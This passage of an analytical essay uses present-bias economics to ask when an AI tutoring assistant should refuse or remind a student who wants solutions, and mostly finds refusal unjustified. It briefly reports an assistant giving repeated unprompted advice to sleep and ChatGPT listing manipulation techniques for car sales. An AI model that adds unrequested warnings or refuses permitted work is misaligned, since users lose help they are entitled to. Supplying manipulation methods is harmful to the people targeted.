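Choices made in advance can also depend on passing moods. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch. A student may likewise make a more ambitious plan when fresh on Sunday morning than when tired on Sunday evening, and the long-run criterion does not determine which plan counts.

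The objection has limits, which Infante and colleagues partly acknowledge. They readily call it a mistake to pay one energy supplier more for the same product that another sells for less, and an error in the student's mathematics is just as clearly a mistake. They also allow that a model with two conflicting systems is perhaps reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. A student who has complained for months about their own habit of asking for solutions too early is closer to that case than to Joe's.

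The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purification by treating preferences as judgements that people reach by weighing reasons, which faulty reasoning can distort and better reasoning can repair. Infante and colleagues answer that sound reasoning may still leave some options unranked. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2023) argues that purification needs no inner agent if rationality is structural, meaning that it depends on how a person's attitudes fit together and not on the process that produced them. This removes the odd psychology, but the student could achieve this fit either by keeping to Sunday's plan or by giving it up. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the inner agent by defining welfare through choices, though Infante and colleagues think that they come close to purification again when they discard suspect choices. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim 2021)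 answers Sugden's wider criticisms.

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues for putting opportunity ahead of welfare. An assistant designed on this principle might offer solutions, hints and a stricter coaching mode, and let the student choose. Its designers would not need to identify the student's true preference. The principle fits less well when a student wants fewer options at midnight, because removing an option also removes an opportunity.

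### What a planner would need to know

Rizzo and Whitman object on more practical grounds in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), arguing that even if people make mistakes by their own standards, planners lack the knowledge to correct them. Sunstein cites the book when he warns that AI may know too little about particular people's tastes and values.

An assistant would have to know the relief, the harm and β, and also what the midnight student is already doing about their present bias. Suppose the student expects to weaken on Thursday and so plans ten problems in the hope of finishing five. An assistant that held them to all ten would be correcting a bias they had already allowed for.

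Sunstein's main example, car purchases, shows how hard this knowledge is to get. In one study he cites, buyers valued a dollar of future fuel costs at only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Other studies suggest that buyers pay close attention to fuel economy, since their choices respond to gasoline prices. The US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that market failures probably existed but that it could not show which ones. Fuel savings at least come in dollars, and researchers have large amounts of sales data. An assistant has no comparable measure of what a student gains from working through a problem alone.

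Sunstein replies that AI can treat people differently. He reports evidence that calorie labels affect people without self-control problems more than those with them, which is roughly the reverse of what a regulator would want. A system that knew more about each person could direct its help better. But sellers can also use this knowledge. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT in 2024 for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, it listed ten techniques and added some remarks on ethics. He therefore wants legal safeguards.

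Another reply draws on Thaler and Sunstein's work on nudges. A cafeteria director has to put something at the front of the counter, and an assistant likewise has to respond to the student somehow. If neither response is neutral, the assistant's developers may as well choose the one they think will help. This is a fair argument for starting with a hint when the request is ambiguous, but it doesn't support withholding the solutions from a student who has clearly asked for them twice. How much an assistant needs to know before it goes further depends on how much harm its errors would do, which is covered in the next section.

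### What people impose on others

Developers and raters decide what an assistant treats as good for its users, so it matters how people make such judgements. Ambuehl and colleagues studied this in 2018 with 303 participants at a laboratory in Cologne. The participants acted as "choice architects", who decided which options another person would have. Each menu had three options combining a payment that day with a payment six months later, such as:

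- nothing that day and €15 later
- €2 that day and €9 later
- €4 that day and €2 later.

The architects could remove up to two of the three options. They could also write a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so they did not need to remove it to express an opinion. Their decisions did not affect their own pay. The other person ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received the highest-ranked one that remained. Removing an option therefore could not spare that person the strain of resisting it.

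The architects removed the least patient option 33 percent of the time, the middle one 12 percent and the most patient one 5 percent. About 38 percent never removed an option in the main part of the experiment. When architects restricted a menu, they said 65 percent of the time that the restriction made the other person better off.

In some rounds, Ambuehl and colleagues delayed all the payments by a week. Present bias should no longer matter when no money is available immediately, and the choice architects seemed to understand this, since they expected others to choose more patiently and did so themselves. Yet they restricted the menus at least as much as before, so they were evidently enforcing patience in general rather than correcting present bias.

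The architects also set limits that reflected their own preferences. Several days earlier, they had made their own choices between earlier and later payments. Among those who sometimes removed options, the most patient set the limit on that day's payment about €1 lower than the least patient did. The architects also assumed that others were like them, and the least patient expected people to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient expected. As a result, 30 percent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9 percent of the least patient quarter.

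The same pattern appeared in opinions on real policies. Participants in Germany who smoked were less supportive of tobacco taxes in Switzerland than those who did not.

These were mostly students deciding about small sums, and the experiment did not involve AI. It is relevant to the people who write an assistant's rules or rate its replies. Someone who takes pride in solving problems unaided may sincerely believe that every student would be better off with hints. Choosing gentler methods does not eliminate this tendency, since architects who never removed an option still advised against impatient options about as often as other architects did. But bad advice harms the user less than a missing option.

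### What an assistant gains by asking

Unlike a regulator, an assistant can ask the student what they want, whether the topic is still on the exam, whether they are ill, and whether they already know the method. It can also correct a student's mistaken belief about how much they learn from reading a solution. The student's answers give the assistant much of the knowledge that Rizzo and Whitman say planners lack.

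Ambuehl and colleagues tested something similar by telling architects how the other person had described themselves. The architects allowed impatient people who often regretted their decisions about €0.31 less on the day than impatient people who were happy with their decisions. Information about a person's own goals therefore changed what others imposed on them, but it did not reduce the architects' tendency to project their own ideals. Information about what people choose did not reduce it either. An assistant might similarly ask about a user's goals and then interpret the answers according to its developers' ideals.

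Asking the student also doesn't settle which self should answer, because the student may judge differently on Sunday, at midnight and after the exam. Sugden (2018), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, raises a similar problem when he accuses Thaler and Sunstein of switching between two readings of that phrase. The wording of the question matters too, since "Do you want to understand this properly?" invites a different answer from "Do you want to get this finished?"

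A stated goal may be an aspiration that the student admires but has never intended to make sacrifices for, like the highbrow films on a Netflix watch list. It may also reflect what parents or teachers expect. A student who says "I want to learn this myself" may be saying what they want to hear, and an assistant that enforces the goal would then be serving their wishes. The assistant can reduce this risk by asking what the student would give up for the goal, such as an hour of sleep on Thursday.

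Goals also change. A student who meant to study mathematics in September may have decided on law by November, and the assistant should not hold them to the old plan. It can distinguish a change of mind from a lapse by asking again when no work is due. If the student still wants the solutions then, they have probably changed their plan.

That test is weaker if the assistant has itself influenced the change. After a year of being given finished solutions, a student may no longer care about solving problems alone and may be content with the result. After a year of hints, the same student might value independence and be grateful for the coaching. In both cases the student would approve of the assistant they had, so their approval cannot show which assistant served them better.

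## How accurate an assistant must be before it resists

When the student writes at midnight, the assistant has only that message and perhaps a few earlier ones. It can't be sure whether the student is present-biased, feverish or already good at the subject, but it has to reply. Whether it should resist depends on how likely the request is to be a mistake, and on how resisting would affect the user if it is and if it isn't.

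Take again a request with an immediate benefit b of 10 from a user with β = 0.7, which is a mistake only if the later harm c lies between 10 and 14.3. Refusing saves a mistaken user at most 4.3. But a user who already knows the method may face a later harm of only 2, and a refusal costs that user 8. If s is the share of refused users who are mistaken, refusal pays when

4.3 × s > 8 × (1 − s),

which means that s must be above 65 percent.

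A reminder requires much less accuracy. Suppose every user loses 0.2 in time and irritation, and only a quarter of the mistaken users drop the request because of it. The reminder does more good than harm when 0.25 × 4.3 × s is greater than 0.2, so s must be above about 19 percent.

Both figures are optimistic because they are based on every mistaken user being at the top of the harmful range. If the harms vary evenly between 10 and 14.3, the average saving is 2.1, and the thresholds rise to 79 percent for refusal and 37 percent for the reminder. The 19 percent figure also depends on the reminder never deterring anyone with a good reason to ask. If it led one in twenty of those users to give up solutions worth 8 to them, the threshold would be 41 percent.

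The table keeps the original assumptions and changes only β.

| β | Most that stopping a mistaken request can save | Share of mistaken users at which refusal pays | Share at which the reminder pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 44% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 65% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 88% | 72% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 94% | Never |

When β is above about 0.93, this reminder does more harm than good even if every user who sees it is mistaken. The stakes are higher if mistaken users don't know that the later harm is 50. A refusal then saves each of them 40, and does more good than harm if at least 17 percent of the users refused are mistaken. But telling them about the harm would usually work as well as refusing, and the other users would lose only the time it takes to read a sentence.

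The share s counts mistaken requests, not present-biased people. Suppose every student has β = 0.7, the benefit is always 10, and the later harm is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 20. Students facing a harm above 14.3 don't ask. Of those who do, only 30 percent are making a mistake, although all are present-biased. On average, refusing everyone would leave the mistaken students better off by 2.1 each and the others worse off by 5 each. So even knowing for certain that a user has a self-control problem would not justify refusing.

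Suppose the assistant also has evidence about each request, and can recognise 80 percent of the mistaken ones while wrongly flagging 20 percent of the sound ones. Out of 100 requests, it flags 24 mistaken ones and 14 sound ones. Refusing all 38 would prevent a loss of about 51 but cause a loss of 70, so 80 percent accuracy still isn't enough to justify refusing. It is enough to justify sending reminders to those 38 students, which would cause a total loss of 7.6 and prevent a loss of about 13. Reminding all 100 students would cause a loss of 20 and prevent a loss of 16.

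### Why a small tax works better than a ban

Economists studying taxes on unhealthy food found a similar difference between mild and severe measures. In *Optimal sin taxes*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2006) added consumers with self-control problems to a standard model of taxation. The reasoning is easier to follow in their 2005 potato-chip model.

Suppose a bag of chips costs 10, counting its price and the later harm to health. An unbiased person buys it if the pleasure is worth more than 10, and a person with β = 0.7 buys it if the pleasure is worth more than 7. The government then adds a tax of 0.2. The unbiased people who stop buying had valued the chips at between 10 and 10.2, so none of them loses more than 0.2. The biased people who stop buying had valued the chips at between 7 and 7.14, so each of them gains nearly 3.

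Suppose each group has 100 people for every unit of pleasure. The tax stops 20 unbiased people, who lose 2 in total, and 14 biased people, who gain 41 in total. If the tax were half as large, the unbiased group would lose only 0.5 and the biased group would still gain about 21. Economists call the gain first-order because it shrinks in proportion to the tax, and the loss second-order because it shrinks with the square of the tax. So if some people are present-biased, a small enough tax does more good than harm. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove this for any mixture of tastes and biases in their model.

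A ban works like a tax so high that nobody would pay it. It stops the unbiased person who values the chips at 18, and so loses 8, as well as the one who values them at 10.1. An assistant's refusal does the same to its users. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that bans are rarely the best policy given how little governments normally know about individuals. The best tax also depends on how common and how strong the bias is. If the later harm is twice the price, the best tax is about 15 percent of the price when half of consumers have β = 0.9, and under 6 percent when one in five do.

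In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) gave the name "asymmetric paternalism" to policies that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to everyone else. Typical examples are clearer disclosure and defaults that anyone can change. A single reminder appears to fit this description. However, the calculation above leaves out tax payments because the government can return that money to consumers, whereas nobody can return the time users spend on a reminder. Halving a reminder's length therefore only halves the loss, and everyone who sees it loses time, including people who were never going to change their minds. This is why the reminder in the table stops being worthwhile when present bias is mild.

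Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, measured costs of this kind in a field experiment on letters comparing a household's energy use with that of others. The letters did more good than harm, but the usual evaluation ignored the costs to recipients and could overstate the total gains by $620 million. As Sunstein notes, some households would have paid not to receive the letters. Allcott and Kessler estimated that choosing recipients well would double the gains.

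### When a nudge moves the wrong people

A measure can move people in the right direction on average and still leave them worse off. *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical market with inattentive people, who consume too many sugary drinks, and health enthusiasts, who consume the right amount. A warning label might have no effect on the inattentive people and make the enthusiasts drink less than would be best for them. Average consumption would fall, as the policymaker had hoped, but nobody would benefit.

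The triangle formula for overuse shows how much this matters. Suppose one user stays 30 minutes too long and another leaves at the right time. If leaving too early costs as much as staying too long, each user's loss grows with the square of the error. A reminder that shortens the two sessions by an average of 10 minutes can have very different results:

| Who responds to the reminder | Errors afterwards | Change in total loss |
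|---|---|---|
| Only the user who stays too long, by 20 minutes | 10 minutes too long; none | Falls 89% |
| Both users, by 10 minutes each | 20 minutes too long; 10 minutes too short | Falls 44% |
| Only the other user, by 20 minutes | 30 minutes too long; 20 minutes too short | Rises 44% |

An operator that recorded only average session length would see the same result each time.

Allcott and colleagues tested this with real drinks. Participants chose between sugary and sugar-free versions at various prices, first without labels and then, except in a control group, with one of three health labels. Just over one in five received a drink they had chosen. The researchers estimated each person's bias from survey questions about nutrition knowledge and self-control. The labels reduced demand for sugary drinks, but more among the less biased participants. Graphic warnings had a larger average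 effect than an enlarged nutrition label, but the researchers estimated that they did less for welfare. Sunstein adds that the average participant would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing the graphic warnings.

Overall, the labels seemed to help slightly where the drinks were untaxed, and to do harm where a well-chosen tax already corrected the average overconsumption. Asymmetric paternalism doesn't account for the second case. If another measure has already offset people's bias, a nudge that removes the bias from only some of them makes those people overcorrect, even if it leaves unbiased people alone.

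The estimates of bias rest on strong assumptions, and Allcott and colleagues doubt that their exact figures would hold elsewhere. Still, an assistant could easily influence the wrong users. If it remarks on Sunday's plan, a conscientious student who has already worked all evening may stay up until three to follow it, while a student who has done nothing ignores the remark.

### Commitment against flexibility

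A refusal also prevents users from acting on things that only they know. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out how much freedom a present-biased person should give up in advance when their future needs are uncertain. In their model, a person divides a fixed sum between spending now and saving for later. Just before choosing, the person learns how urgent their present needs are, which nobody else can verify. It would be best to set the split in advance if needs never varied, and to leave the person free if they had no present bias.

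When a present-biased person's needs vary, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, provided there is an upper limit to how urgent those needs can be. For many common patterns of need, the best arrangement is that minimum with complete freedom to save more.

Suppose that needs range from 0.5 to 1.5, with an average of 1. A person with β = 0.7 and a need of 1 spends as much as an unbiased person with a need of about 1.43 (1 divided by 0.7). When the need is above 1.05, the person wants to spend more than any need in the range could justify. From the earlier point of view, freedom to choose has no value in those cases, so a limit should apply. Amador and colleagues show that the limit should also apply at somewhat lower needs. The best limit allows the amount of spending that would be right for the average need among the cases it affects. If all needs between 0.5 and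 1.5 are equally likely, the limit applies in 69 percent of cases when β is 0.7 and in 14 percent when β is 0.95.

Practice is to the student what saving is to the saver. To match the minimum saving requirement, the student would agree on Sunday to attempt, say, three of the ten problems alone, with solutions to the rest available on request. Refusing all solutions would suit only a student whose circumstances never change.

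The condition that needs have an upper limit is hard to meet. Amador and colleagues give an example with no upper limit in which complete freedom is best, and students do have emergencies that no Sunday agreement would anticipate. If the assistant could confirm that a student had a fever, it could lift the agreed limit for that student alone. But anyone can type that they have a fever, and if the assistant always believes them, it can't enforce the agreed limit.

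Amador and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies to a paternalist who disagrees with another person's priorities. The paternalist would still need to know β and the range of needs, and probably knows less about both than a student who sets their own limit.

### What each form of resistance requires

An operator can stop soliciting further use without knowing anything about the individual user. It needs only general evidence on whether notifications and questions at the end of replies help people. An assistant can also withhold flattery without evidence about the user, but it must judge the work correctly, because telling a student that a sound proof contains an error would do real harm.

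General evidence can also justify an occasional reminder if it shows that enough people who make such requests at such times regret them for good reason. Evidence about the individual matters more as reminders accumulate. The nurse on night shifts loses the 0.2 again with each reminder, so one explanation from her should be enough to stop them. Any user who kept receiving the unprompted advice to sleep that Anthropic's Claude has given would face the same repeated loss.

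Giving a hint first is similar to a reminder as long as the student can get the solutions by asking again. Withholding them after a second request takes as much evidence as a refusal. Suppose the extra message is a loss of 0.5 for every student, and the hint persuades half of the mistaken students to try the problem themselves, for a gain of 4.3 each. The hint is then a net benefit if more than about 23 percent of the students who get it are mistaken. Hinting first may well be a reasonable default in a tutoring product, where most users have come to learn. It is less reasonable in a general assistant, where the same question may come from a teacher preparing an answer key.

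Before refusing, the assistant must have good reason to think that this user is making a mistake with this request. A late hour and an earlier mention of an exam will seldom raise the probability of a mistake above 65 percent. The user's own instruction from Sunday is much better grounds, because it gives the assistant permission to refuse.

### Rival assistants and operators' interests

A refused user can often get the same thing elsewhere. Suppose the immediate trouble of switching to a more compliant assistant is equivalent to a loss of 0.5. The user with a later harm of 2 switches and loses 0.5 instead of 8. A student with β = 0.7 and a later harm of 12 weighs that harm at 8.4, still sees a benefit of 1.6 in asking, and also switches. This leaves the student 2.5 worse off, compared with 2 if the first assistant had complied. Only a student who barely wanted the solutions gives up. If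 the later harm is 14, the apparent benefit is just 0.2, and giving up leaves the student 4 better off.

Easy switching therefore makes refusal more like a small tax that nobody refunds. Being able to switch limits the harm from wrong refusals, but it also removes most of the benefit of correct ones. Users whose school chose their assistant may be unable to switch, so they can lose the full 8 when it wrongly refuses them.

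Users' ability to switch assistants also limits how strict a single operator should be. *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* (Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky, 2019) estimates that the best nationwide US tax on sugary drinks is 1 to 2.1 cents an ounce. The best tax for a single city could be as much as 60 percent lower, because residents can shop outside it. An operator that resists alone has the same problem, and it may be worse, because a user who leaves for good loses the first assistant's honest feedback, while a shopper who buys soda in the next town still pays the city's tax on other days.

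Operators have a financial interest in how much people use an assistant. One that charges by use has a reason to call every reminder paternalistic. One that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind each reply, so it saves money when its heaviest users take a break, and it could present this cost-saving measure as concern for their well-being. Sunstein's warning about self-interested choice engines applies to both. A useful check is to compare how often an operator's assistant resists users who pay per message and users who pay a flat fee. If it suggests breaks only to flat-fee customers, their welfare is probably not the main reason.

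### A mode that users choose for their long-term good

Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one widely available mode that developers train and test for long-term well-being. Users would opt in, and the default assistant could stay as it is. The mode is meant for personal matters such as relationships, habits and hard decisions. In this mode the assistant would first nudge the user, then challenge them if necessary, and in serious cases suggest outside help. It would justify any pushback by the user's own goals or by the evidence, and the user could overrule it.

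Training such a mode requires information that ordinary preference ratings do not contain. The easiest method that Anderson and colleagues suggest is to score individual replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. Developers could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The hardest method is to wait and compare whole conversations by how much regret or clarity they produced. This comes closest to measuring what matters, but regret is unreliable for the reasons given in the previous section, and people who answer a survey weeks later may differ from those who don't.

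Opting in gives the assistant permission to push back and probably raises the share of users who benefit. Letting users overrule the assistant reduces the harm of mistaken pushback from 8 to the time it takes to send another message. It also reduces the benefit, since a tired student can overrule the assistant at midnight. A delay before the override took effect would help, but it would also hold up the feverish student.

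Naive users may never choose the mode, since they expect to behave well without it. Others may choose it and gain nothing. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that commitment can harm people who pick the wrong contract, and presents evidence that people often pick the wrong one. A student who underestimates Thursday's temptation might choose a coach too mild to stop them, then overrule it every week. They would put up with the pushback and still not do the problems.

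An assistant could instead resist by default and let users ask in advance to be exempt, as with O'Donoghue and Rabin's tax exemption licences. This reaches naive users, but it also burdens people who never had a chance to ask. In their model, the best tax is therefore lower when more people had no chance to buy a licence. If half of consumers have β = 0.9 and the later harm is twice the price, their formula gives a tax of about 27 percent of the price when four in five people could have bought a licence beforehand, and 15 percent when nobody could. By the same reasoning, an assistant should resist less with new users and could resist more with those who have already had a real opportunity to choose. Asking everyone once, at a time when no work is due, would reach more people than an option in a settings menu.

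Anderson and colleagues accept that opting in does not remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels still influence people's choices. They want providers to disclose what each mode aims at and to repeat their evaluations after major updates. Providers should also test whether the pushback helps. They could switch it off for a random half of the users who chose the mode and ask everyone some weeks later how things had gone. They would need to report the effects separately for users with different goals and habits, since a good average could hide the pattern that Allcott and colleagues found with drink labels.

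The proposal keeps preference training for everyday tasks such as coding and summarising. The student's midnight message looks like one of these tasks, so an assistant in its default mode would probably treat it as one. An opt-in mode for personal matters would then make no difference to the student unless they had mentioned on Sunday that doing the problems alone was a goal.

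## Laboratory and field estimates of present bias

A reminder that is worth sending if β is 0.7 can do more harm than good if β is 0.95. Economists have published hundreds of estimates of β, but the results depend heavily on whether people were choosing between sums of money or between unpleasant tasks.

### Choices about money

In the simplest method, a researcher finds what sum today a person values as much as $50 in a month, and what sum in a month they value as much as $50 in two months. Suppose the answers are $40 and $44. Both choices involve a one-month wait, so a person with constant impatience would give the same answer twice. If every dollar is worth the same to the person, β is 40 divided by 44, or about 0.91.

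Many researchers now use convex time budgets, in which people divide money between two dates instead of picking one. A participant might split $20 between today and three weeks from now, with interest on whatever they leave for later. Researchers vary the interest rate to see how readily the person moves money between dates, and shift both dates into the future to see whether the person treats today differently from other days.

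Both methods may fail to measure present bias, because people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. Ericson and Laibson trace this objection to the economist Frank Ramsey. He pointed out in 1928 that someone who can borrow and lend at a given interest rate should value future money at that rate, however they feel about future pleasure. A student who badly wants a night out can choose the larger, later payment and pay for tonight with a credit card. People may also choose $40 today because they doubt that the researcher will pay them in a month.

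### Work scheduled in advance and again on the day

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, avoided these problems by asking people to schedule work. They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, and based their main analysis on 80 of them. The tasks were transcribing blurry Greek letters and completing rows of Tetris, and each took a little under a minute. In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates. Depending on the rate, each task done in week 2 saved exactly one task in week 3, or more or less than one. In week 2 they made the same decisions again, without seeing their earlier answers. A computer then randomly picked one decision from the two weeks, and the participant had to carry it out. Everyone who finished the study received $100 in week 7, so the decisions affected when people worked but not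 their pay.

On average, people assigned 26.6 tasks to week 2 when deciding in advance and 24.1 when week 2 arrived, a drop of about 9 percent, or roughly two minutes of work. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β for work at 0.89. The same people also divided money between dates, with immediate payments made in cash, and their β for money was 0.97.

Converting two minutes of work into a β of 0.89 requires an assumption about how quickly work becomes more unpleasant as it piles up. In the fitted model, the unpleasantness of a day's work rises with the number of tasks, including ten compulsory ones, to the power of about 1.6. A person with no steady impatience who had to split 50 tasks one-for-one between two weeks would plan 25 for each. With a β of 0.89, they would do 21.5 when the first week came and leave 28.5 for the second. If the power were 2, the same behaviour would imply a β of 0.82.

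Augenblick and colleagues considered other reasons why people might choose less work when the day came. Lack of time was an unlikely reason, since participants had about eight hours left on average when they decided. New information is harder to rule out. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a proof by Strack and Taubinsky that, if researchers see only which option people prefer, a revised choice can also result from something the person learned in the meantime, as with the student with a fever.

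Optimism may also cause people to break their plans. In another experiment with real tasks, Gibson and co-authors examined how people responded to information about their own past choices. The responses ruled out present bias as the only source of broken plans but were consistent with optimism. The researchers suggest that such information can reduce procrastination. If so, an assistant might help a student more by mentioning how their last three Sunday plans turned out than by withholding anything.

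Some features of these experiments could make present bias look weaker than it is. Because the computer picked one decision at random to take effect, each choice in week 2 had a 9 percent chance of counting. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to schedule thirty to fifty minutes of tasks and found far stronger present bias when a choice was certain to take effect. A student who asks an assistant for solutions is practically certain to get them. The Berkeley participants had also agreed to wait seven weeks for $100, so they may have been unusually patient.

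### The dispute over money

The small present bias for money fits Ramsey's argument, but other results do not. Augenblick and colleagues recorded choices that implied annual discount rates of 40 to 140 percent. These rates are much higher than ordinary interest rates, so participants were evidently not just comparing the experiment's returns with those available from a bank.

Another reply is that many money experiments pay even their "immediate" rewards too late. *How Soon is Now?*, a study of 494 people in Kenya, tested this by paying some participants straight after the session and others at the close of the business day. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) compared many experiments and found stronger present bias where people received the money by the end of the session. But late payment cannot be the whole explanation,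 since the Berkeley participants also got their cash immediately.

Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for both money and food among 697 low-income high school students in China. Both measures predicted their drinking and academic performance. Ramsey's argument may apply less to people who can't easily borrow, because for them a payment today may well mean a better meal today. Money tasks can therefore detect present bias in some groups, but a β near 1 for money is weak evidence that a user isn't present-biased about effort.

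### What people expect of themselves

Researchers measure naivety by asking people to predict their later choices and comparing those predictions with their actual choices. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 participants for seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do immediately and on later dates at various wages. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gave a β of 0.83. They largely failed to predict this difference. According to one version of the abstract, estimates for individuals implied that people understood only 9 to 18 percent of their own bias.

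Cerrone and colleagues found that people were more aware of their own present bias. Their online participants made similar choices on three consecutive days and received all their pay on the third. Pay was therefore delayed on the first two days and immediate on the third, which let the researchers separate present bias for effort from present bias for money. The 80 people in the final sample chose 14 percent fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one and predicted a gap of about 10 percent. Depending on the model, estimates of β for effort ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, and estimates of the β that people believed they had ranged from 0.80 to 0.88. For money, β was not clearly different from 1.

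Cerrone and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the earlier study's partly because predicting tomorrow may be easier than predicting next week. The gap they found between actual and believed β could also be due to chance.

People who are only partly aware of their present bias fail to foresee their worst mistakes. A student with a β of 0.70 who believes it is 0.80 will ask for solutions that bring a relief of 10 whenever the later harm is below 14.3, but expects to ask only when it is below 12.5. The unexpected requests, with a harm between 12.5 and 14.3, cause the largest losses. A limit that the student sets in advance will therefore tend to miss the cases where it would have helped most.

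### Saving and borrowing

Economists can also estimate β from household finances. Many American households pay high interest on credit card debt while building up retirement savings that they can't easily touch. Steady discounting has trouble explaining both habits at once, because a person patient enough to save for retirement should not be willing to pay credit card rates. In *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman (2007) modeled households with uncertain incomes and searched for the β and δ that best reproduced these patterns. They estimated β at about 0.70 and annual δ at about 0.96.

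This estimate has the advantage of coming from decisions with larger consequences than two minutes of Tetris. But its accuracy depends on the model's. If some households borrow because they misunderstand compound interest, the estimate will include the effect of that misunderstanding as present bias. Few researchers have measured both present bias and people's awareness of it from behaviour outside the laboratory. In their study of smartphone use, Allcott and colleagues could name only five other papers that did.

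### Averages across studies

Imai and colleagues collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used convex time budgets. About 77 percent of the estimates were below 1. The average was between 0.98 and 0.99 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort, depending on the statistical method. Estimates for whole groups of participants ranged from below 0.7 to above 1. Only 24 of the estimates, from nine studies, concerned effort.

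Averages like these can exaggerate present bias if researchers are less likely to publish results that fail to show it. Small, imprecise studies that get published will then show too much bias, rather than scattering evenly around the true value. Imai and colleagues found signs of this pattern, especially for effort, and tried several corrections. One extrapolates from the published studies to a hypothetical, perfectly precise study, and it moved β for effort to 0.99, which is almost no present bias. Two others gave 0.90 and 0.93. No correction method is always best, and they settled on a range of 0.90 to 0.93.

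A newer meta-analysis of 86 studies, *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), points to a stronger bias. Its estimate of β for money is 0.94 after correcting for selective reporting (95 percent confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97). For other rewards, the estimate is 0.75 (0.64 to 0.86), with no evidence of selective reporting. This category is broader than effort, so 0.75 does not directly replace the 0.90 to 0.93 that Imai and colleagues reported. Both papers support a larger bias for experiences than for money, but they leave considerable doubt about its size for work such as the student's problem set.

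### What the demand for commitment shows

Economists have often treated demand for commitment devices as evidence that people are present-biased and know it. In week 4 of their experiment, Augenblick and colleagues let participants raise the probability that the computer would pick from their advance decisions from 10 to 90 percent. When this was free, 47 of the 80 accepted. Their estimated β, based on behaviour in the first weeks, was 0.84, compared with 0.97 for those who declined.

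Hardly anyone would pay even $0.25 for the commitment device. Ericson and Laibson list this general reluctance to pay for commitment among the field's open questions. Low stakes may explain it here, since the people who wanted commitment had moved only about three minutes of work from one week to the next.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) question whether accepting a commitment shows a self-control problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, they offered gym members contracts that penalised exercising too little and contracts that penalised exercising too much. About half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second, although few people can need both. Some participants may have judged an unfamiliar offer carelessly, or accepted it because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Carrera and colleagues also found that making people more aware of their bias reduced demand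 for commitment. Cerrone and colleagues cite this as a reason to measure awareness through predictions instead.

Allcott and colleagues reply that the criticism applies less to their smartphone experiment. Carrera and colleagues studied a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, whereas the smartphone users set limits repeatedly and kept them for twelve weeks. A second measure, based on how much people valued a payment for using their phones less, implied an even larger perceived problem, and people who scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others. The link between present bias and commitment in the Berkeley experiment is also evidence that choices to commit were not pure noise, but the link is not very robust, since a simple yes-or-no measure of bias from the same early weeks did not predict who would commit.

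The number of users who turn on an assistant's coaching mode during sign-up is therefore poor evidence of how many need it. The number who have overridden it, returned to it, and still use it after several months would be better evidence.

### How much resistance the estimates justify

The table repeats the earlier calculation with the measured values of β, for a request that brings a relief of 10. The last two columns again make the generous assumption that every mistaken user faces a harm at the top of the range.

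| Source of the estimate | β | Largest harm at which the user still asks | Share of mistaken users at which refusal pays | Share at which a reminder pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, Berkeley experiment | 0.97 | 10.3 | 97% | Never |
| Money, average of 86 studies | 0.94 | 10.7 | 92% | Never |
| Greek letters and Tetris | 0.89 | 11.3 | 86% | 63% |
| Transcription over seven weeks | 0.83 | 12.0 | 80% | 39% |
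| Non-monetary rewards, average of 86 studies | 0.75 | 13.3 | 71% | 24% |
| Online tasks over three days | 0.70 to 0.79 | 14.3 to 12.7 | 65% to 75% | 19% to 30% |
| Household saving and borrowing | 0.70 | 14.3 | 65% | 19% |

An assistant that knew nothing about individual requests would fall well short of most of these thresholds. If later harms are spread evenly from 0 to 20, as in the earlier example, 25 percent of requests are mistakes when β is 0.75, while the thresholds rise to 83 percent for refusal and 48 percent for a reminder. Reminding everyone would do more good than harm only if β were below about 0.67. The confidence interval for non-monetary rewards extends that low, but none of the estimates in the table is that low.

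Present bias of the size economists have measured is therefore a weak reason to refuse an informed user. It can justify reminders if there is reason, such as a plan the user mentioned earlier, to think the request is more likely than usual to be a mistake.

### Differences between people and between tasks

A confidence interval around an average β shows how precisely researchers have estimated the average, but individuals vary much more widely. In the Berkeley experiment, individual estimates for effort had a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.20. About 56 percent of participants were present-biased, while 29 percent chose more work when the day came than they had in advance. Some of this variation is measurement error, because each person made only twenty decisions.

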